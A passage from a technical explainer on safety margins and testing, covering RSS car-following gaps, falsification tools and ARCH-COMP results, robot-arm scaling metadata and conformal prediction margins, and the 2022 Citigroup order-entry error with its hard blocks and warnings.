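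Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never runs into the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. While the gap is long enough, the cars can't be touching. When it first becomes too short, the rear car responds, and the formula ensures that it either restores the gap or stops in time. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this rule in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software and motion.

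### Which assumption to check first

To find out how wrong each assumption would have to be for the manoeuvre to become unsafe, an engineer can change one value at a time until the required gap reaches 50 metres.

| Assumption | Assumed value | Value at which the car has no margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car's speed | 20 m/s | 21.6 m/s | +8% |
| Rear car's braking | 4 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² | −15% |
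| Front car's speed | 20 m/s | 15.7 m/s | −22% |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.80 s | +60% |
| Front car's braking | 8 m/s² | 13.0 m/s² | +63% |
| Rear car's acceleration while responding | 2 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² | +169% |

The rear car's speed has to change by the smallest percentage to use up the safety margin, but a car can measure its own speed accurately, so its braking is a more likely problem. The braking distance is by far the largest term in the formula, and a 15% loss of braking is enough to use up the margin. The response time would have to increase by 60% to do the same, so the engineer should normally check the brakes before the computer.

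This order could change with better data, because a percentage doesn't show how likely a change is. The car can brake up to 0.6 m/s² less hard or respond up to 0.3 seconds slower before the manoeuvre becomes unsafe. If test records show that braking typically varies by 0.3 m/s² and response time by 0.1 seconds, the braking margin is twice the typical variation and the response-time margin is three times. If fog makes response times vary by 0.2 seconds, the response-time margin falls to 1.5 times the typical variation, and response time becomes the more urgent check.

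The required gap also depends on why braking is weak. If snow limits the rear car's braking to 2.5 m/s² and the front car's to 3 m/s², the gap falls to about 32 metres, because the front car also takes much longer to stop. The drivers should still slow down, since a stationary obstacle would not give the rear car that extra distance. Worn tyres or a heavy load on the rear car weaken only its own braking, so they are more dangerous under this rule than snow.

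Smaller changes can also combine, as they did with the bank account. A response time of 0.7 seconds raises the required gap to 46.7 metres, and braking of 3.6 m/s² raises it to 46.5 metres. Together they raise it to 53.1 metres, which is more than the car has.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because no car can predict exactly how hard the car ahead will brake. Assuming very hard braking makes the rule safer but slows traffic. If the rule assumed the front car could stop instantly, the required gap in the example would be 65 metres, and every car would have to treat the one ahead as a stationary object.

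### A case the formula misses

The proof of the formula assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest expected braking. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that RSS does not cover situations in which the rear car can brake harder.

For example, a car at 30 m/s might be catching up with a lorry at 20 m/s. The car holds its speed for 0.5 seconds after the lorry starts to brake, then brakes at 8 m/s², while the lorry can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a required gap of 15 + 56.25 − 50 = 21.25 metres. But the car gains 23.5 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, 3.5 seconds after the lorry starts to brake. A gap of 22 metres would therefore satisfy the formula, yet the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

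The formula misses this collision because it compares only where the two vehicles would stop. A tester who simulated the whole manoeuvre and checked the gap at every moment would find the collision.

### Scoring a whole drive

To test a complete drive, engineers need a score that covers every moment. *Signal temporal logic* is a notation for requirements that involve time, such as "the speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds". It also provides a score, called *robustness*, for by how much a drive meets or misses a requirement. The score is positive if the drive met the requirement and negative if it didn't. It equals the smallest margin at any moment if the requirement must always hold, or the largest if it must hold at least once.

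Suppose the front car in the earlier example brakes gently, at 2 m/s² for two seconds. The rear car keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds.

| Time | Front car's speed | Rear car's speed | Actual gap | Required gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 m | 40.4 m | 9.6 m |
| 1 s | 18 m/s | 20 m/s | 49 m | 45.1 m | 3.9 m |
| 2 s | 16 m/s | 18 m/s | 47 m | 38.4 m | 8.6 m |
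| 3 s | 16 m/s | 16 m/s | 46 m | 28.4 m | 17.6 m |

The robustness of this drive is 3.9 metres, the margin after one second. The actual gap is shortest after three seconds, but the margin is largest then because both cars are slower and neither is gaining on the other, so a tester who recorded only the shortest gap would select the safest moment in the table.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a safety filter on a neural network that had learned to drive in four simple simulated settings. The filter replaced manoeuvres that it judged too risky, and the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. But the reported minimum distance also fell in all four settings, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 when merging. If that distance were used as the safety margin, the filter would appear to have made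 driving more dangerous.

Robustness measures how close the outcome came to breaking the requirement, not how much the circumstances would have to change to break it. In the example, the robustness score is 3.9 metres, but the front car would only have to brake at about 3.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² for the margin to disappear. Finding such a threshold usually takes a search.

### Searching for a violation

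A falsification tool repeats a simple loop:

1. It chooses the inputs for a simulated drive, such as how hard the driver presses the throttle at several points in time.
2. It runs the simulation and calculates the robustness.
3. If the score is negative, the tool has found a violation and stops. Otherwise it uses the scores so far to choose new inputs that might lower it.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle over a 50-second drive, and three set the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in those 20 seconds, so the robustness is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2, which violates the limit and gives a robustness of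 −0.2.

The tool can get stuck because only the worst moment of a drive affects the score, so most changes to the inputs may make no difference. In the table above, the score would still be 3.9 if the rear car drove a little better or worse in the third second. The score can also have many low points that aren't violations, and a tool that always moves towards a lower score may settle in one of them.

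Combining different units causes another difficulty, called the *scale problem*. One test requirement for the simulated car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers, the amount by which the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm and the amount by which the speed stays below 35. If the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the speed at 30, these numbers are 1,000 and 5, so the score is 1,000. Changing the car's speed then affects the score only if it also changes the engine speed. The tool therefore learns to slow the engine, and may ease off the throttle when the car must go faster to violate the requirement.

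The tool can also find only drives that its inputs can represent. For example, seven throttle values can't represent a driver who taps the pedal twenty times.

### What the 2025 and 2026 competitions found

Developers compare their tools every year in a competition called ARCH-COMP. In the 2026 edition, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) also gives results for a purely random search. The table compares random search with two of the eight tools: CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning to learn which inputs lead towards a violation, and ForeSee, which is designed to avoid the scale problem. Three of the requirements concern a line of five cars in which four follow automatically.

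| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap never exceeds 40 | 10 of 10 (16) | 10 of 10 (5) | 10 of 10 (39) |
| Every gap stays above 7.5 for 50 seconds | 6 of 10 (397) | 10 of 10 (40) | 10 of 10 (102) |
| One gap regularly returns to at least 8 for 5 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (44) | 8 of 10 (523) |
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (31) | 8 of 10 (473) |

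Each entry shows how many attempts found a violation, with the average number of simulations in the successful attempts in brackets. Random search is good enough for the first requirement and outperforms ForeSee on it. It never finds a violation of the last requirement, because violating it takes almost full throttle and almost no braking at several points in time. Such combinations lie near a corner of the space of possible inputs, where random points rarely fall.

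The shape of the throttle and brake inputs can matter more than the search tool. One requirement is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When participants could choose the input shape, random search found a violation in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. When the rules required throttle and brake to jump between constant levels, it found one every time, after an average of 21 simulations.

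Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner, because each tool has strengths and weaknesses and many have no results for some of the tests. They also independently checked many of the reported violations and couldn't confirm all of them. FalCAuN, for example, checks the simulation only at separate points in time, so it can report a violation that disappears when the moments in between are included.

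A simulated steam condenser must keep its pressure within a narrow range. None of the tools that reported results for it in 2026 found a violation, but a year earlier a tool called FReaK had found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK first learns a simplified model of the system, then calculates which inputs would bring that model closest to a violation. It did not take part in 2026, so someone who read only that year's results might have concluded that the condenser was safe. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that a tool based on decision trees found violations in two tests where FReaK had missed them in 2024, including one about an aircraft avoiding the ground.

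The tool Part-X estimates what share of all possible inputs would cause a violation, which is meant to make an unsuccessful search more informative. For the requirement that every gap stay above 7.5, it found violations in nine of ten attempts, yet its 95% confidence range for the share was 0 to 0 at the precision reported. The violations presumably take up a tiny part of the input space, so a range of 0 to 0 doesn't show that there are none. Khandait and colleagues report these figures without analysing them in depth.

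Language models are the newest kind of search tool. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of recent simulations, and asked it for the next inputs to try. It ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements when compared with the 2025 competition results. On six, it found a violation in the first simulation every time. A language model can predict from the names "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle will make the car go too fast, whereas a numerical tool needs simulation results to find this.

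It did much worse where the names were less helpful. On one requirement for a magnet controller, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while random search succeeded in all ten. It also never found the steam condenser violation, although its limit was 100 simulations instead of 1,500. These test problems have been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training and could do worse on a company's unpublished designs.

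### Pairs on either side of the boundary

A falsification tool stops at the first violation it finds, which may be far beyond the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. To locate the boundary, testers look for two nearly identical scenarios, one that passes and one that fails.

The search is easy when only one parameter varies. In the earlier drive, the rear car keeps the required gap if the front car brakes at 2 m/s², but at 4 m/s² the gap is up to 2.4 metres too short, with the largest shortfall after two seconds. The tester tries the midpoint, 3 m/s², which passes, and then the midpoint between 3 and 4, which fails. After five simulations she knows that the drive passes at 3.44 m/s² and fails at 3.50. The failure gives an upper bound of about 1.5 m/s² on the distance from the original drive to a violation. The pass gives a lower bound only if harder braking by the front car never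 makes the rear car safer, which is true here but not in every scenario.

When a scenario has many parameters, the boundary between passing and failing is a surface. Repeatedly halving the distance between one pass and one fail finds a single point on that surface, and probably not the nearest one. In 2018, Galen Mullins and colleagues published a method that covers more of the surface. It builds a quick statistical model from the simulations already run and uses it to choose new scenarios where the vehicle's behaviour seems likely to change. It then groups the results so engineers can see which kinds of scenario are close to a failure.

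In 2020, Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella presented DeepJanus, a tool that finds the boundary where a neural network starts to fail. It evolves pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one on which it fails. They tested it on networks that keep a simulated car in its lane, with the shape of the road as the input. For a well-trained network, almost all the roads at the boundary were unrealistic and broke normal rules of road design, whereas many were ordinary roads for a poorly trained one. The pairs are therefore useful for judging whether failures begin inside or outside the range of roads that a car might actually meet.

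DeepJanus needs a simple description of its inputs, such as a few points that define a road. Photographs have no such description. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Mimicry, a tool for testing networks that classify images. Mimicry finds the category the network rates second most likely for an image, then blends in features of that category until the network rates the two almost equally likely. If a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 5 and ranks 6 a close second, Mimicry makes the 5 look more like a 6.

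Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and another tool on five collections of images. Mimicry came closer to the boundary, and human judges considered more of its images valid, especially in the more complex collections. The study did not test driving, and its boundary is the point where the network's answer changes, which is a rule boundary. If an image really is halfway between a car and a truck, an uncertain output may be reasonable.

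### Failures that no driver could have avoided

A search for collisions can find some that aren't the car's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others on a motorway. Any of them could swerve into it, and it would have no room to avoid the collision, so the only way to rule this out would be not to drive at all.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate these cases in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. They test neural networks that choose actions step by step, and call a situation a *bug* only if the network could reach an unsafe state from there and some other way of choosing actions would certainly have avoided it. A *fault* is the decision that takes the system from a situation where safety is still guaranteed to one where it no longer is.

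Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² after a response time of 0.5 seconds. Another car pulls in front of it at a steady 10 m/s. The rear car closes 5 metres before it responds and another 6.25 metres while it slows down, so it needs a gap of at least 11.25 metres. If the other car pulls in 8 metres ahead, braking can't prevent a collision. If it pulls in 15 metres ahead, braking can prevent one, but a rear car that waits a full second before braking will still crash. Its fault is not braking by 0.875 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 6.25 metres and braking can still just prevent the collision.

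Jain and colleagues ran their method on simple planning and control problems, including a car-following task. Their most effective algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and in nearly all of those it found only one. Developers can use these faults to correct specific decisions. The researchers also checked whether changing a single decision would have kept each run safe, and found that a considerable share of the bugs required changing more than one.

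Ordinary falsification tools don't separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, and neither does adaptive stress testing unless a second system is tested in the same encounters, as in the aircraft example. But the definition of a bug can also miss bad driving, because it requires an alternative that is safe whatever happens. On a motorway where any neighbouring car might swerve at any time, no such alternative exists, so even accelerating towards a wall would not count as a bug. RSS avoids this by limiting what a car has to expect from others, for example by assuming that they brake at no more than 8 m/s². Testers who want to sort failures into avoidable and unavoidable ones need similar limits, and changing those limits will move some failures from one group to the other.

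### From the simulator to the road

All these searches depend on simulation, because testing on real roads takes too long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculate that demonstrating this would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. That is too few for 95% confidence, which would require about three billion hours without a fatal accident, by the formula behind the 59 reactor runs. Any change to the driving software could introduce a new failure, so the count would have to start again.

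Some companies instead count how often a safety driver has to take over. Takeovers are more common than accidents, so the data accumulates faster. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the link between near misses and accidents holds in rare and difficult situations. A car can also get an excellent record by driving on empty roads.

They are equally sceptical of simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. Engineers then change the program, and once in 100 million hours the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't include the drivers' reaction, it will miss a risk ten times larger than the target. The example shows that success with one program can't guarantee success with the next, though it doesn't show how often simulators fail like this.

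In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues took scenarios from a simulator and repeated them with a real automated car on a test track. Scenarios that were safe in the simulator were nearly always safe on the track, but a sizeable share of the simulated failures did not recur. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors that can measure disagreement between a proof and a simulation by checking whether the simulated cars move as the proof's mathematical model assumes. Engineers derive the monitors from that model. Similar checks on a real car could reveal when its brakes or response time no longer match the values in the formula.

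Pairs of scenarios near the boundary are especially sensitive to simulator errors. In the pair above, the passing drive has 5 centimetres to spare and the failing one is 11 centimetres short. If the rear car's real brakes are 1% weaker than the simulated ones, the required gap grows by about 55 centimetres and both drives fail. The original drive, with its margin of 3.9 metres, still passes.

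## Robot arms: the nearest failing action and margins over many steps

A robot arm closing its gripper around a mug may have only a few millimetres to spare, and a single task can take hundreds of commands. The approved action is one command, or a short series of them, from a policy that learned to control the arm. Many such policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Tai studied how one of these models can fail even when the network, the images and the instruction are all correct.

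### From the network's output to a movement

The network doesn't output centimetres. For each direction of movement it outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, and separate software converts it into a command. The software uses a small file of statistics, the *scaling metadata*, which lists the 1st and 99th percentiles of each movement in the training data. For an output z, the command is

command = q₀₁ + z × (q₉₉ − q₀₁).

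Suppose the correct percentiles for sideways movement are −0.6 and 0.6. An output of 0.5 gives a command of 0, so the arm doesn't move sideways. If an engineer instead copies the file from a related set of tasks, where the percentiles are −0.3 and 0.7, the same output gives a command of 0.2. For any output z, the error is 0.3 − 0.2z, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A reviewer who compares only the network files will find no difference.

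The arm's controller then converts the command into a physical movement. In an example configuration from robosuite, a toolkit for simulating robots, a command of 1 moves the gripper 5 centimetres along an axis or rotates it by half a radian (about 29 degrees). The error of 0.2 would move the gripper 1 centimetre to the side.

### The nearest failing action

Tai measures how far a single successful command is from the unsafe region. This *local margin* is the straight-line distance from the command to the nearest one that makes the task fail.

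If the gripper has 8 millimetres of clearance on its left and 15 on its right, the margin is 8 millimetres, or 0.16 in command units. An error smaller than 0.16 can't cause a failure at that step, and a larger one can do so only in certain directions. For example, a shift of 1 centimetre hits the mug if it is to the left but not if it is to the right. Unlike the robustness score of a simulated drive, this margin measures how much the action itself would have to change to cause a failure.

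Tai looked for cases where the wrong metadata was enough to cause a failure, without assuming that anyone knows the margin when the robot is in use. To calculate the margin, an engineer would have to work out the result of every possible command from the arm's current position.

### Replays with the wrong metadata

The tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. Tai took 30 recorded demonstrations from each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and converted the movements into the numbers a network would output. He then converted those numbers back into movements, using either the correct metadata or metadata from a related group, and replayed the movements from the same starting position. The results include only demonstrations that succeeded with the correct metadata.

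| Group of tasks | Successes with correct metadata | Successes with each wrong file | Failure rate with wrong files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 | 8, 5 and 2 | 71% to 93% |
| Spatial | 26 | 4, 3 and 0 | 85% to 100% |
| Object | 28 | 0 with all four files | 100% |
| Long | 23 | 1, 0 and 0 | 96% to 100% |

Tai also tried mixtures of the correct and wrong files. For the most damaging file in the Goal group, the number of successful demonstrations fell from 28 to 17 with a quarter of the change, to 7 with half and to 0 with three quarters, then rose to 2 with the full change. A larger error can therefore be less harmful than a smaller one, so a successful replay with one error doesn't prove that every smaller error is safe.

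These replays don't measure the local margin, because the wrong file shifts every command. A failure may come from one large error or from many small ones that add up. In the robosuite configuration, an error of 0.11 in a position command is 5.5 millimetres. If each command is relative to the arm's current position, twenty such errors in the same direction add up to 11 centimetres. A failed replay shows that the errors were too large for that demonstration, but not which command caused the failure.

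### A check before the robot moves

Tai proposes a check called ExecSpec, which an engineer can run without the network or a simulator:

1. Convert a set of recorded movements into network outputs, using the correct metadata.
2. Convert these outputs back into commands twice, once with the correct metadata and once with the file on the robot.
3. Measure the distance between each pair of commands.
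4. Report the average, the largest typical values and the share of distances above a chosen threshold.
5. Report which directions of movement changed most, and whether the two files treat the gripper differently.

A large distance shows that the robot will not carry out the policy the reviewer approved, but a small distance doesn't show that the robot is safe. Among the Goal replays with wrong metadata, 29% of those with an average distance below 0.05 failed, as did about 94% of those with an average of 0.15 or more. Tai reports the share of distances above 0.20 but warns against treating that figure as a safety limit. With one wrong file, only 0.4% of the commands moved by more than 0.20, yet 23 of 28 replays failed.

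The check also needs a trustworthy copy of the correct metadata. An engineer who has one can detect a wrong file by comparing it with that copy, but ExecSpec also estimates how much the difference matters. Tai recommends recording a digital fingerprint of the metadata alongside the network.

### Can a policy correct the error as it goes?

A replay repeats fixed movements, whereas a working policy sees new camera images and might correct itself. Two other studies suggest that this ability often isn't enough. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran published policies in simulation and found that treating absolute positions as relative movements reduced success to zero. Both formats contain seven numbers, so software can't distinguish them using the data alone. In another case, giving a policy the wrong measurement of the arm's own position cut its success rate from 97.8% to 42%.

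*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested real arms on sequences of five tasks. When each task used its own metadata in both training and testing, the policies scored an average of 62.0 out of 100. When training stayed the same but every task was tested with the first task's metadata, the average fell to 25.9. The first task still had the correct metadata, so the fall on the other four was probably steeper. The swap changed the scaling of the arm's measured position as well as its commands, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on commands.

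Metadata can also reduce the margin when it is the same in training and use. Hong and colleagues made every range 2.5 times wider in both, and the average score fell by about 24 points on each of the two sequences they tested. One likely reason is that the same small error in the network's output then moves the arm 2.5 times as far.

### Right at each step, wrong in most episodes

When an obstacle moves, the arm also needs a margin for errors in predicting where the obstacle will be. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) used *diffusion policies*, which turn random numbers into short series of commands, so they can suggest several movements for the same situation. Their controller, CAST, generates eight suggestions and checks whether each keeps the arm clear of the obstacle. It then carries out the safe one that a separate set of networks rates most likely to complete the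 task.

The check subtracts two margins from the predicted clearance, one for errors in the arm's movement and one for errors in the obstacle forecast. If the predicted clearance is 6 centimetres and the margins are 2 and 3 centimetres, 1 centimetre is left, so the suggestion passes at that step. It must pass at every step in the series.

An engineer could set the forecast margin to cover the error 99% of the time at each step, but an *episode*, one complete attempt at a task, has many steps. If it has 100 and the errors are independent, the chance that the margin covers all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the error will exceed the margin at least once in about 63% of episodes.

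Real steps aren't independent, because each position generally depends on the one before, as Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*. If an obstacle suddenly turns, several forecasts in a row may be wrong. We can therefore infer very little from the 99% figure alone about how many episodes will be error-free. With 100 steps per episode, all the errors could fall in the same 1% of episodes, leaving the other 99% error-free, or every episode could have exactly one error, leaving none error-free.

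### Calibrating on whole episodes

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted error rate among the steps. To keep errors to at most 5% of 100-step episodes, the method would allow a 0.05% chance of error at each step. This works even when errors depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But when errors cluster, the margins are wider than necessary.

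Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by giving each episode a single score based on its largest error. Moroncelli and Roveda use a similar method:

1. Record the obstacle's movements and the forecasts over n episodes.
2. Divide each forecast error by the margin for that step, and keep the largest ratio in each episode.
3. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate ε, select the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
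4. Multiply every margin by the selected ratio.

With 99 recorded episodes and a permitted rate of 5%, the engineer selects the 95th smallest ratio. A new episode of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its largest ratio has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the selected one. This holds however the steps within an episode depend on each other.

This method also needs less data. An engineer needs at least 19 recorded episodes to set a 5% limit for whole episodes, but 1,999 to set a 0.05% limit for each step. But with only 19 episodes, the true coverage can differ noticeably from 95%. Even with 99, it typically varies by about two percentage points from one set of recordings to another.

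### What the wider margins changed

Moroncelli and Roveda tested this on Can, a simulated task in which an arm picks up a can and delivers it. An episode lasts up to 300 steps, and the policy chooses four steps at a time. The obstacle moved slowly, and its tracker had 5 millimetres of noise. They compared a cautious version of CAST with a simpler *filter*, which takes one suggestion and changes it as little as possible to make it safe. Each pair of figures gives CAST first and the filter second, from 200 episodes each.

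| Margins | Factor | Episodes with a forecast outside its margin, offline | The same, with the arm running | Episodes with a collision | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% at each step | 1.00 | 73.3% | 56.5% / 62.5% | 0% / 0% | 70% / 47% |
| 50% of episodes | 1.07 | 50.5% | 40.0% / 41.5% | 0% / 0.5% | 69% / 43% |
| 80% of episodes | 1.17 | 18.5% | 16.5% / 18.5% | 0% / 0% | 67% / 39% |
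| 95% of episodes | 1.30 | 4.1% | 4.5% / 5.5% | 0% / 0% | 64% / 38% |

Widening the margins by 30% reduced the share of episodes with an uncovered error from 73% to about 4%. For the two narrowest sets of margins, the rates were clearly lower with the arm running than in the offline test, probably because an episode can end early when the arm delivers the can, while the offline test counts every decision. For the two widest sets, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other.

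The wider margins didn't reduce collisions, because none occurred with the narrower margins either. An obstacle can move outside the margin around its forecast position without causing a collision, either because the arm is far away or because the obstacle moved farther from the arm than expected. The arm also had a separate margin for its own movement. But by the formula used for the 59 reactor runs, 200 episodes without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the true collision rate is below about 1.5%. The arm completed fewer tasks with the wider margins, and the test was too small to show the benefit of the guarantee they provided.

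The guarantee is weaker than 95%. It limits the chance of a collision to 5% plus the chance that an error in the arm's movement uses up the remaining clearance. The researchers did not calibrate that second part, but they measured it at 12% of episodes for CAST with the widest margins, which gives a total of 17%. It had been 5.5% with the original margins. Widening the margin for the obstacle leaves less clearance to absorb the arm's errors.

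A metadata error would belong to this second part if it occurred after the safety check. An error of 5.5 millimetres per command could shift the arm by 2.2 centimetres over four commands, more than the 2 centimetres that Moroncelli and Roveda allow for errors in its movement. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacle doesn't react to the robot, but a person might.

Their test with a simulated wheeled robot and a crossing pedestrian shows more benefit. Over 1,500 episodes, wider margins reduced CAST's contact rate from 2.4% to 0.7%, but the share of tasks completed safely fell from 73% to 60%. Part of the problem was that CAST used an unchecked correction when it found no safe suggestion. When it instead braked along a path it had already checked, it completed 81% of tasks safely. The contact rate rose to 1.3%, but all the contacts happened after the robot had stopped.

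### A safe step towards a dead end

The next few steps aren't a reliable guide to the whole episode, even when the forecast is perfect. In another test, a forbidden zone blocked one of the two routes that the wheeled robot had learned. With CAST, the robot never entered the zone, but in 15% of episodes it started along the blocked route and stopped short of the goal. The policy had no safe way to continue, even though each movement had passed the safety check.

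Moroncelli and Roveda then made the controller simulate what the policy could do after each suggestion. Looking one, two or four decisions ahead made almost no difference, but when the controller looked eight ahead, the robot got stuck in only 0.4% of episodes. The simulation has to extend past the point where the robot commits to a route.

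## Trading orders: mistakes that small variations do not reveal

A trader can cause a failure by typing the right number into the wrong box, much as a wrong scaling file could make a robot arm fail even though its control network was correct. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. In this example, the approved action is the order that the firm's software passed on for trading.

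Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the same main figures.

### A number in the wrong field

The trader wanted to sell a *basket*, a group of shares traded together, that matched an index of European companies outside the UK. The order software had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order was about 7,700 times too large. Multiplying the two figures gives $446 billion, slightly more than the $444 billion in both notices. Neither notice explains the difference.

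The trader checked the order but looked at only one field on the screen. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value.

The FCA lists what happened to the basket next:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
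|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits in the order software | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last two rows total $1.4 billion less than the $189 billion above them, presumably because the firm had already sold that much. The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake. After about ten minutes, a risk screen showed that the desk had sold far more than it should have, and the trader cancelled the order a few minutes later. The $1.4 billion sold was 0.3% of the basket and 24 times the intended amount.

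An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings.

### Hard blocks and warnings

Citigroup's order software had two kinds of limit. A *hard block* stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A *soft block* only produces a warning, which the trader can dismiss.

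| Limit on 2 May 2022 | What it applied to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Each share order | Hard block |
| 200 million shares | Each share order | Hard block |
| $50 million | Each share order | Warning |
| 30% of an average day's trading in that share | Each share order | Warning |
| $100 million | The whole basket | Warning |

No hard block applied to the basket's total value. Its 349 orders averaged $1.27 billion, so most of them were below the $2 billion limit. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have prevented the incident.

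The warnings were easy to miss. The software put 711 messages in one window and showed only the first 18, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings without scrolling down. According to the PRA, the warning about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, that warning didn't give the total. A final window showed the remaining $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

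A hard block is a rule boundary, but a warning is one only if the trader stops. A tester who treated the $100 million warning as a firm limit would conclude that the basket could be at most $42 million too large. If the trader dismisses the warnings, only the limits on single orders remain, and these would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion (349 orders of $2 billion each).

Firms still need warnings, because a hard block set low enough to catch every mistake would also stop legitimate large orders. But frequent warnings lose their effect. In a 2020 incident, another trader on the desk closed the same kind of window and explained that it appeared often. That year, internal auditors found that managers did not monitor how traders overrode warnings in this software. A firm that records overrides can see whether traders ever stop when warned, and if they almost never do, it shouldn't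 count the warning as protection.

Hard blocks also need supervision. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a maximum order size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of these changes raised the limit. A different control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set threshold. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

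The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *market access rule*, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is outside set limits, it appears to be a duplicate, or it would take the customer or the broker past a total credit or capital limit. Brokers must keep direct control of these checks and review them at least once a year. They largely choose their own limits, so a limit as loose as Citigroup's $2 billion per order could still be a weakness.

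### A test set of plausible mistakes

If a tester had varied the intended $58 million by 10% either way, the basket would have ranged from $52.2 million to $63.8 million, always below the $100 million warning level. The actual mistake took only one entry in the wrong field, but it produced a basket far outside this range.

The perturbation set for a typed order therefore needs to include the mistakes people make when typing orders. After the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets in London. The table shows how this block and the older $100 million warning would respond to several mistakes in the same order.

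| Mistake | Result | Warning at $100 million | Hard block at $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount 10% too high | $63.8 million basket | No | No |
| Order sent twice | Two $58 million baskets | No | No |
| Buying instead of selling | $58 million bought | No | No |
| Missing decimal point (58.0 becomes 580) | $580 million basket | Yes | No |
| Cents entered as dollars | $5.8 billion basket | Yes | Yes |
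| Dollars entered as index units | $444 billion basket | Yes | Yes |

The new block would stop the mistake of 2 May, but a trader who dismissed the warning could still send a basket ten times too large. No limit on size can detect a purchase that should have been a sale, even though this mistake leaves the desk $116 million away from its intended position. The software would have to compare the order with the client trade behind it to catch the mistake.

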